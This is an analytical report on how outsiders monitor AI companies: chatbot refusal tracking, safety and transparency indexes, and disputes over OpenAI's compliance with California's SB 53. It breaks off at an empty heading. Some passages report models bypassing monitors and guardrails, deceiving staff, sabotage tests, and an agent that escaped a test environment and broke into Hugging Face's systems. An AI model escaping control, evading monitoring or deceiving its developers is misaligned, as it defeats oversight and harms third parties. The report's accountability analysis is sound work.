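Companies also have rules that they never publish in full, such as which topics a chatbot should avoid. Because there is no page to archive, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tries to detect changes in these rules from the chatbots' answers. Its system, AI Watchman, sends the same requests to several models every two weeks and records which they refuse.

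The researchers took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese internet. They matched these to 3,121 Wikipedia pages and fixed the version of each page so that later edits could not affect the results. The system asks a model to "repeat after me", followed by the text of a page. Wikipedia's neutral style makes a model less likely to refuse because of crude language or a one-sided argument. The system then looks for error codes and phrases such as "I can't repeat".

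In the summer of 2025, the team tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and moderation filter, a separate program that flags harmful text. They also tested the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot in both English and Chinese. Average refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. The clearest difference was on the Chinese topics, where DeepSeek refused about 31% of requests and GPT-5 refused 0.4%.

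Dai and colleagues read GPT-5's lower refusal rate as confirmation of OpenAI's statement that the model refuses less. This evidence is weaker than it looks because about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, compared with 5% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, the rates are nearly the same, at roughly 1.2% and 1.1%. Length may not always have been the real reason, since GPT-4.1 repeated many longer pages. The count also leaves out answers that failed to repeat the text without openly refusing, which the researchers found increasingly common in newer models like GPT-5.

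They also found two unannounced changes. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for abortion pages rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% soon afterwards. OpenAI had not announced any change of policy on abortion.

These percentages are based on only about ten pages per topic, so the 20% for abortion was two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", and the increase for Israel was probably about four. In 173 cases, GPT-4.1 was also inconsistent, sometimes repeating a page and sometimes refusing to.

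To check the result on abortion, Dai and colleagues ran several requests 100 times each. GPT-4.1 refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused the unrelated page "Skilled worker". It openly refused the page "Abortion" 88 times and failed to repeat it the other 12. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although the regular checks had never recorded a refusal of that page. The team concluded that refusals had probably increased.

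That seems reasonable, but the repeated runs came only after the increase. They show that the September refusals were not a fluke, but not how often the model would have refused the same pages in August.

The cause is even harder to establish. The researchers point out that Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion medication on 3 September, but stress that any link is speculation. The dates are too imprecise to support a link, because a round of requests takes about ten days and AI Watchman labels every answer with the date the round finished. Some of the answers dated 2 September may therefore be from late August. OpenAI could also have changed the model for technical reasons unrelated to any policy on abortion.

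AI Watchman reaches the models through the interfaces that companies offer to programmers, so its results may differ from what ordinary users see. Feldmann and Gosain (2026) found that the web versions of ChatGPT and Gemini moderated sensitive statements more strictly than the versions for programmers. AI Watchman approximates ChatGPT by combining GPT's answers with the moderation filter's results, but this may not reproduce everything OpenAI does on its website.

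More repetition would help, but it would cost more. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute that favours this kind of monitoring, calls it costly and complex, especially across many models and languages. Running all 3,121 pages 100 times would take more than 300,000 requests per model in every round. Repeating a small, fixed sample of pages each time would cost much less and would at least give researchers a baseline when refusals next increase.

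## Grading companies with expert panels and questionnaires

To learn about practices that companies have not published, some monitors send developers a questionnaire. They add the answers to the public documents and ask experts to grade the whole file. Experts can judge things that a yes-or-no check of published text misses, such as whether a safety policy is any good. But the grades depend on who answers the questionnaire and who grades the file.

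### How the AI Safety Index works

A prominent example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute published the fourth edition in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it into 37 indicators in six categories.

| Category | Indicators | Examples of what they cover | Highest grade |
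|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | B- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Risk thresholds, who has authority to act on them | B- |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds humans | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers | B |
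| Information sharing | 10 | Voluntary codes, incident reporting, positions on regulation | B+ |

On 20 April the institute emailed the companies a 35-question survey about matters they seldom disclose, including whistleblowing policies, outside testers' financial ties to the companies, and the risks of models that only employees use. Seven reviewers then received the evidence. Six are academics, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the seventh, Sneha Revanur, heads the campaign group Encode.

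Reviewers read the evidence in the categories they know about and give each company one letter grade per category. They decide for themselves how much each indicator matters and do not have to score indicators individually. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades within each category. It then averages the six category scores with equal weight, so an indicator in a category with four indicators counts, on average, 2.5 times as much as one in the category with ten.

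### The July 2026 grades

| Company | Grade | Score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

On the scorecard, a company gets a letter grade only if its score reaches that grade's value, so OpenAI's 2.28 is a C because a C+ requires 2.3. The institute nevertheless calls it a C+ in its written results, the same grade OpenAI had in the previous edition, so it is safer to cite the number than the letter.

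The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Anthropic's rewritten promise is the best known. One reviewer noted that OpenAI's framework now lets the company adjust its requirements according to what competitors do, and judged that Google DeepMind had effectively cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the finding as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

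The grades barely reflect this retreat. Anthropic received the highest mark for safety frameworks, although one reviewer thought its change had undermined such frameworks "across the board". That mark is reasonable if reviewers are grading current policies, since they considered Anthropic's the most detailed. But a company can then abandon a strict promise and still outrank one that never made any, so its grade doesn't show whether it keeps its promises.

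### The companies that did not answer

The four companies that ignored the survey came in the bottom four places. They averaged 0.58, compared with 1.83 for the five that answered.

The scoring method creates part of this gap, because answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If reviewers had weighted all ten equally, getting full marks rather than none on that indicator would have raised a company's overall score by about 0.07 points. That is a small amount, but xAI missed a D- by only 0.05 points.

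Companies could lose more by not using the survey to describe unpublished policies. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, but Meta and Google DeepMind gave the reviewers survey answers and related material to assess, such as an anonymous hotline. Meta received a D+ for governance and Google DeepMind a C-. The four companies that did not answer the survey received a D- or lower in that category.

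Z.ai answered the survey but finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not, and Z.ai's governance grade was lower (F against D-). Companies with good practices also have more reason to fill in a survey about them, so failing to answer probably explains only some of the gap between companies that responded and those that didn't.

The reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing evidence, which the averaged grade doesn't show. On governance, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that there were also no reports of these companies retaliating against whistleblowers.

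### Mistral's objection

Mistral came last in its first appearance in the index. The French company told the news agency AFP that the institute had designed its framework for closed models, according to Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*. Mistral releases the weights of many of its models, so customers can download and modify them. It argues that the index penalises this approach, because those customers decide how to tune and deploy a model and can build the safety controls their setting needs.

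This is a fair complaint about a few indicators. One grades companies on whether they prevent people from removing a model's safeguards by training it further, which is very hard once people have the weights. Safety benchmarks may also miss controls that customers add later. But both belong to the current harms category, where Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which also release many open-weight models, each got a C- while Mistral got an F.

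The objection is weaker elsewhere, because a company that releases weights can still publish a safety framework, as Mistral promised at Seoul to do, or adopt a whistleblowing policy. It can also answer a survey. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said his staff had contacted Mistral many times. Mistral says it complies with the EU's AI law.

Mistral probably disagrees with its critics about more than methodology. Constantin (2026), in *'A cover for the negligence'*, reported that in September Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, described the American debate about AI safety as a cover for rivals' "negligence" and said the company would not slow down.

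### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by academics at Stanford and other American universities, measures only how much companies disclose, not whether their practices are safe. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself; and 36 concern its use and effects.

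The researchers asked 23 companies to each write a report addressing every indicator. Seven agreed, down from 14 the year before. The researchers wrote reports for six others they considered important, including Anthropic, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, using both their own searches and an AI agent. On average, the agent found more than the humans on 13 indicators per company and less on eight. It also returned irrelevant material, so the researchers reviewed everything it found.

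The other ten companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, received no score. One said it was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer. Apple and xAI both refused, but Apple does not appear in the ranking, while xAI shares last place with the image generator Midjourney, at 14 points. IBM came first with 95.

Two researchers scored each company independently on every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time, compared with about 76% in Wang and colleagues' study of the White House pledges. They then sent provisional scores to all 13 companies, including those that had not taken part. Companies had a week to make a first response, and many followed up with long email exchanges and meetings.

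On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on about 19 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.7 points. Nearly a quarter of the average final score therefore came from this stage. The team publishes the resulting reports, so outsiders also get the information. However, the process favours companies willing to put staff time into it. The seven that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for the other six. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that effort makes a considerable difference.

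### Why the average fell from 58 to 41

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues present the latest figure as a decline in transparency, but they had rewritten most of the test. Of the 100 indicators, only nine stayed the same, 55 were new, and 36 came from modifying, splitting or merging old ones.

Many of the changes made points harder to earn. In 2024, for example, a company could get a point by clearly describing several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimised in the later stages of training. A company that published equally detailed documents in both years could therefore lose the point.

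The set of companies and the sources of evidence also changed. The researchers relied on existing public information in 2023, on companies' own reports in 2024, and on both in 2025. The averages therefore can't show how much of the 17-point fall came from companies disclosing less.

Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Researchers could measure the wider trend by comparing the nine unchanged indicators for companies scored in both years, or by rescoring the 2024 documents using the 2025 criteria.

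The AI Safety Index is more stable, since 35 of its 37 indicators come from the previous edition. The two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, are in the current harms category. xAI failed that category, and reviewers cited reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of minors. The new indicator on incidents may therefore explain part of xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh.

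### What ESG ratings show about disagreement

Several agencies rate companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records, and investors have long used these ratings. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same companies. The correlation between pairs of agencies averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they are unrelated. An earlier version of the study, with five agencies, found an average of 0.61, according to MIT Sloan.

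Berg and colleagues attribute 56% of the disagreement to measurement (agencies assess the same topic differently), 38% to scope (they include different topics) and 6% to weight (they give topics different importance). They also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall opinion of a company influences the scores it gives on particular topics.

The two AI indexes agree more closely than most pairs of ESG agencies. The correlation between their scores is about 0.84 for the eight companies that appear in both. That is a small sample, and the two editions came out seven months apart. Much of the agreement also comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google taking the top three places among these eight companies in both indexes. For the other five companies, the correlation is only about 0.45.

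The two indexes differ most clearly on DeepSeek. It came eighth of nine companies in the AI Safety Index, with an F, but scored 32 in the Transparency Index, ahead of Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and xAI.

Most of this difference seems to come from scope. DeepSeek earned many of its transparency points for disclosing its model's design and the computing resources behind it, which the AI Safety Index does not cover. The Index instead has a category on existential safety, where DeepSeek got an F.

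Wan and colleagues gave DeepSeek three of the four points for openness about how its model should behave. One of the four is for showing users the model's reasoning, so DeepSeek must have earned at least two points for publishing its rules for the model, the style of response it wants, or its system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message). The Future of Life Institute, however, credits DeepSeek with neither a published system prompt nor a behaviour specification. The two teams may have required different levels of detail, or DeepSeek's disclosures may have changed between editions.

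Weighting made little difference. If the institute had weighted its six categories by their number of indicators, DeepSeek would still have received an F.

The rater effect is a greater risk for the AI Safety Index than for the Transparency Index. A reviewer who distrusts a company can lower its grade for a whole category without saying which indicator determined the grade. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how often its reviewers agree. It could publish the range of grades in each category without naming the reviewers.

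Making every rater use the same method would remove some of these disagreements, but Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose that for ESG ratings. They argue it would lock in an imperfect measure and make it easier for companies to manipulate. The same is probably true of AI, where researchers are still working out what to measure.

### Whether survey answers are evidence

The Future of Life Institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and must assume their official reports are truthful. A survey answer is therefore an unverified disclosure, like a company's blog post.

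But a survey can prompt companies to disclose information they would not otherwise have published. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies they studied disclosed how they protect model weights from theft, while most White House signatories had published nothing on the subject. They attribute the improvement partly to new disclosures companies made for the index.

Answers are also useful when other evidence can test them, because a company can otherwise look better than it deserves. The reviewers considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable in quality, but marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what a person may say about the company.

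An answer that reflects badly on a company is usually more credible than a flattering one. OpenAI was the only company to disclose when outside testing took place relative to its own internal use of a model. It said the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", and the institute now recommends that OpenAI assess a model's risks before broad internal use. Companies that didn't disclose their timing avoided this criticism, which gives them a reason to stay silent again. Reviewers can counter this by grading a refusal to answer at least as severely as an unfavorable answer.

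### The raters' own interests

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the subjects it grades. It says it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in early 2026, and that it wants the index to create "reputational pressure" on companies.

Some indicators reward companies for agreeing with the institute. One is whether a company endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Another covers companies' positions on safety regulation. A company can oppose a bill and still keep every promise it has made, so neither indicator helps much in checking commitments.

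However, these two indicators, both in the information-sharing category, have little effect on the ranking. Without that category, the letter grades in the other five would put the companies in the same order, except that Alibaba Cloud would overtake Z.ai.

The decision to include existential safety matters more. The institute notes that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address it, and companies get their lowest grades in this category. Without it, Anthropic would rise from a C+ to a B- and OpenAI from a C to a C+, while the top four would stay in the same order. The institute's choice to include it therefore lowers grades across the industry but has little effect on which companies lead.

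Raters can also have ties to the companies they score. Kevin Klyman, one of the Transparency Index's lead authors, started work at Google in October 2025, two months before publication. The paper discloses this and states that the team had already finalised the scores, that Klyman then left the project, and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

The Future of Life Institute publishes the grading sheets and the companies' full survey answers, so readers who distrust the institute can still use its evidence. Another team could grade the companies from the same material with different reviewers.

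## Checking OpenAI's releases against California's SB 53

Since the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect, monitors can argue that a large developer violates the law, as well as its own commitments, when it ignores its safety framework. The Midas Project has twice made that argument about OpenAI.

### What the law requires

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

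Each of these large developers must write, publish and comply with a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside testing and the security of unreleased model weights. The developer decides the content, so it can choose high thresholds or vague safeguards. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Monitors therefore get an explanation that companies could previously withhold, although a weaker rule may have applied for a month before outsiders see it.

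A large developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The report, which can be part of the system card, has to summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk under its framework, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

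SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and prohibits large developers from making such statements about compliance with their frameworks. It makes an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, but not for failing to follow a framework. A company that honestly misreads its own framework might therefore break the law by not following it, even if the exception covers its statements about compliance.

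Only the state attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. A watchdog can therefore only publish its evidence and hope that the attorney general acts. Amendments to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature.

### What the state sees and the public does not

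A developer may redact the documents it publishes under SB 53 to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A developer would therefore struggle to defend an unexplained gap in a system card as a redaction.

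Other records go to the state but are not public. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. SB 53 exempts the incident reports and risk summaries from California's public-records law, along with whistleblower reports from employees who work on these risks.

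From 2027, officials will produce annual reports with combined, anonymous information about incidents and whistleblowers' reports. The law requires no such report about the internal-use summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish those assessments, but the amendments that reduced the penalty also made the assessments confidential.

Many incidents will never reach the office, because an incident generally counts only if it causes death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The one exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Mother Jones relayed an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had bypassed monitors and guardrails. Most were not public, and none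 of those was known to have caused tangible harm, so few would probably meet the definition. OpenAI had voluntarily described six cases of concerning behaviour in September.

### The two accusations

The Midas Project, which had earlier graded companies on their Seoul promises, first accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 in February 2026. OpenAI has subpoenaed the group in a separate dispute. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the accusation and the company's reply. In September, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reported the group's second accusation, that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year.

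| | February: GPT-5.3-Codex | September: GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Accusation | OpenAI rated the model "high" for cyber risk but lacked the required safeguards against misalignment | OpenAI published no risk tiers for these models, and no assessment of loss of control |
| Framework | A high cyber rating requires these safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment" | OpenAI uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publishes "details of these assessments" |
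| System cards | OpenAI's internal monitoring was not yet adequate for this purpose | Ratings under an older framework, with no tiers |
| OpenAI's reply | The safeguards are needed only if the model can also act autonomously for long periods | It is confident that it complies, and the older framework remains the foundation of its approach |

Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging their research.

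### Did GPT-5.3-Codex need the safeguards?

The February dispute is about one table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For each dangerous capability, the table lists the risks in one column and the safeguards in another. The safeguards for high cyber capability include protection against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, without any condition about autonomy.

The condition OpenAI relies on is in the neighbouring column, in a sentence that begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The sentence describes one of the listed risks, that a model able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, OpenAI says that it had recently realised the wording was ambiguous, and that it intended the safeguards to be necessary only when a model has both capabilities.

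This reading has some basis, because the framework calls the safeguards "risk-specific" and the only listed risk that involves a misaligned model is the one that mentions autonomy. But OpenAI put other conditions in the safeguards column itself, such as requiring protection against misuse only for external deployment, and could have put this one there too. The framework separately lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response when a model with long-range autonomy gets a high rating in any category, so the cyber clause would add little if it also applied only to autonomous models.

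Outside readers have mostly sided with the Midas Project. Mowshowitz (2026), in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, found the passage unambiguous, as did Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. The most useful reading may be one that predates the dispute. When the framework came out in April 2025, the online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that a high cyber rating "probably" triggered misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. The Midas Project's reading is more natural, but that "probably" suggests a court might accept OpenAI's.

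Even if OpenAI is right about the clause, it has to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The framework defines this as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient for something like a serious cyberattack. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown this ability in proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed the result. OpenAI concedes in the system card that it has no robust test for this ability.

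The evidence in the card is mixed. OpenAI writes that the model's performance in simulated network attacks suggests "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw that the model was still finding new results after tens of hours of work. But the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

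OpenAI rated the model high for cyber risk because it could not rule that level out, but it accepted a lack of evidence as enough to conclude that the model was not autonomous. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI should have applied the same caution to both capabilities. That would have been safer, but the framework may not have required it, because OpenAI had not set a threshold for long-range autonomy.

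The documents largely show that OpenAI did not have adequate safeguards in place for internal deployment. It had been monitoring its staff's use of its Codex models for five months, but only after the fact, and it acknowledges in the card that this could not prevent harm as an adequate safeguard would. Gallagher points out that the card's introduction refers to "activating associated safeguards", which could mislead a reader who stopped there.

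OpenAI could have avoided most of this argument by rewriting the clause before the release and publishing its reasons, as SB 53 allows. Instead, it explained the clause's intended meaning in the system card and promised to clarify the framework later.

### Did OpenAI have to publish risk tiers?

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second safety framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements. OpenAI identifies this document as its framework under SB 53. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It describes tiers from 1 to 3 for each of these except harmful manipulation, because OpenAI considers its approach there still exploratory.

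Nolan and Forlini write that OpenAI committed to giving each new model a tier in all four categories, and that it has not done so for any major release since May. They seem to be right about the releases, since OpenAI did not dispute the point in the reply they quote, or point to tiers published somewhere else. But their account of the commitment goes further than OpenAI's text. OpenAI says that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it publishes details of its assessments when it launches a model, but it never expressly promises to publish a tier number.

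Readers can still work out the tier for cyberattacks. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" under its Preparedness Framework, and the definition of that level is almost identical to that of Tier 3 in the new document. The upper two tiers for biological and chemical weapons also match the older framework's levels. On these subjects, OpenAI's answer that the Preparedness Framework remains its foundation is reasonable, though readers should not have to compare two documents to find the tier.

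The answer is much weaker on loss of control, which is not a category in the older Preparedness Framework. That framework tracks whether models can speed up AI research, including their own improvement, but the new tiers also cover whether a model can deceive people, evade monitoring and act without permission. OpenAI states in the new framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks. If it made such an assessment for GPT-6 Astra, SB 53 required it to publish a summary by the time of release. If it made no such assessment, it seems to have departed from its framework.

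OpenAI might reply that its system cards already cover loss of control under other headings. The GPT-5.3-Codex card, for example, includes tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, for sabotage and deception. Similar tests in the later cards might count as an assessment of loss of control, although OpenAI would still have to explain how the results relate to catastrophic risk. It could also point out that it describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, which would help to excuse a missing number but not the lack of an assessment.

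The count of three violations is also debatable. Under SB 53, giving outsiders a model mainly for them to evaluate is not deployment. If that was the main purpose of the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI did not have to publish a transparency report for it.

### What California's attorney general has done

After the February accusation, a representative of the attorney general's office told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing state laws, including those on AI transparency. The office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Neither accusation appears to have led to a lawsuit or penalty by early December 2026.

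That silence is weak evidence about the merits of the complaints, because the office could have rejected them or could be gathering documents for a case. It can obtain a penalty only by suing, so a lawsuit would probably be the first clear sign that it agreed with the Midas Project.

### The Hugging Face letter

Other states have been more outspoken about a different event. In July 2026, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. California's attorney general did not sign the letter.

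The 15 officials wrote that OpenAI may have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They asked it to preserve 11 categories of records and to stop running similar tests until it could show it could control them. They did not cite SB 53, which none of them can enforce.

The letter is good evidence that the officials were reviewing OpenAI's conduct, but it adds little about the conduct itself because its account of the intrusion comes from press reports and from what OpenAI and Hugging Face had published. The officials asked OpenAI only to keep its internal records, not to hand them over, so the request made no new information public.

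The intrusion is still relevant to the February dispute. Some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for internal deployment, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). Those safeguards were meant to address the danger of a model breaking out of a sandbox. But the models involved were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the intrusion doesn't show what that model could do in February.

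It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion to California. Without deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, OpenAI would have had to report it only if the models had deceived the company to get around its controls or monitoring. OpenAI has since asked for a broader law. In August it urged California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for incidents such as breaking into computer systems, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. One executive quoted in the article said the change might be necessary but could burden smaller competitors.

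### New York's deadlines and Illinois's audits

Two similar state laws take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a first violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. The shorter deadline should get information to officials sooner, but it won't help outsiders decide whether a company followed its framework.

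Illinois's SB 315 could help more. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An analysis for the California Assembly describes an earlier version of SB 53 that would have required yearly outside audits of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols from 2030. Lawmakers dropped that requirement before passing the bill.

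An auditor with access to internal files could answer questions that the published documents leave open. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the files might show how OpenAI's experts decided that the model was not autonomous, and whether anyone before the release had read the cyber clause as OpenAI does. For GPT-6 Astra, they could show whether the company assessed loss of control at all. The public would benefit only if the auditor could publish enough of the findings. The auditor would also have to choose between the two readings of the cyber clause, with no more authority than OpenAI or the Midas Project to say which was legally correct.

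All of these laws could be short-lived. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws. Gallagher notes that the recommendations included no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification.

### Whether binding frameworks lead companies to promise less

A company that can face a penalty for breaking its own rules has a reason to write weaker ones. Gallagher argues that Anthropic has already done this. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. According to Gallagher, the compliance framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

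OpenAI now has a similar arrangement. It says it designed the Frontier Governance Framework to meet "baseline legal requirements", while the Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go further. For instance, under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, a critical cyber rating requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The new framework places the same capability in Tier 3 but sets out no specific response to it. OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations and says it will not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds what OpenAI itself considers acceptable.

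The new framework also lacks an equivalent of the clause at the centre of the February dispute. If OpenAI released another model like GPT-5.3-Codex today, the Midas Project could not make the same accusation from the new text alone.

This doesn't prove that SB 53 caused companies to promise less. Anthropic also weakened its voluntary policy, mostly citing competitors and politics. OpenAI wrote its new framework partly for the European Union's code of practice, which the European Commission was due to start enforcing in August 2026, according to METR's *Frontier AI regulations*. Both companies have kept their voluntary frameworks, so the public has more text to check than before.

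The voluntary frameworks may still matter legally because California's ban on misleading statements covers what a developer says in any document about managing catastrophic risk. If OpenAI told the public it was following the Preparedness Framework while knowingly ignoring an important part of it, the attorney general might have a case.

Mowshowitz similarly complains that SB 53 punishes OpenAI for having made good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them. The February accusation depends heavily on OpenAI's admissions in the system card. A company that had a vaguer framework and disclosed less in its system card would have given the Midas Project much less to quote. Mowshowitz also thinks the fines are too small to justify delaying a release by even a day. If so, they are probably also too small to explain much of the retreat, and companies may be more worried about headlines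 saying they broke the law.

Minimum standards would limit how far a company could weaken its framework. Gallagher suggests copying American accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. The policy writer Dean Ball says SB 53's lack of detailed rules is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for lawmakers to define the best standards. An expert body would partly answer that objection because it could revise its rules faster than a legislature, but no such body exists yet.

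Until one does, monitors need to keep both of a company's frameworks and record which one the company had designated under the law when it released each model. OpenAI designated its new framework between the two accusations, so the February and September cases have to be judged against different frameworks.

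## Training-data summaries in California and the European Union

SB 53 lets developers decide most of what goes into a safety framework. Another California law, AB 2013, took effect at the same time and specifies 12 topics that developers must cover in a public summary of their training data. The European Union requires a similar summary. Developers have revealed little under AB 2013 so far, and xAI has gone to court to avoid revealing more.

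### What AB 2013 requires

Under section 3111 of the California Civil Code, a developer must post a training-data summary on its website before it makes a generative AI system available to Californians, even if the system is free. The duty also covers systems released since 1 January 2022, and it applies again whenever a system is substantially modified. Unlike SB 53's main duties, it has no size threshold, so it can apply to a small company that retrains someone else's model. Systems used solely for security or for flying aircraft are exempt, as are defence systems available only to federal bodies.

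The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on a law blog, reproduces the 12 topics. Most call for facts, such as the datasets' sources or owners, their size, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. For two topics, developers must also explain how the datasets further the system's intended purpose and why they cleaned or modified the data.

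California's AB 2013 calls for a "high-level summary" but doesn't define how detailed the summary must be. It has no penalty of its own. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects the attorney general to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. As of January 2026, the attorney general had issued no guidance on what a summary should contain.

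### Three companies' summaries

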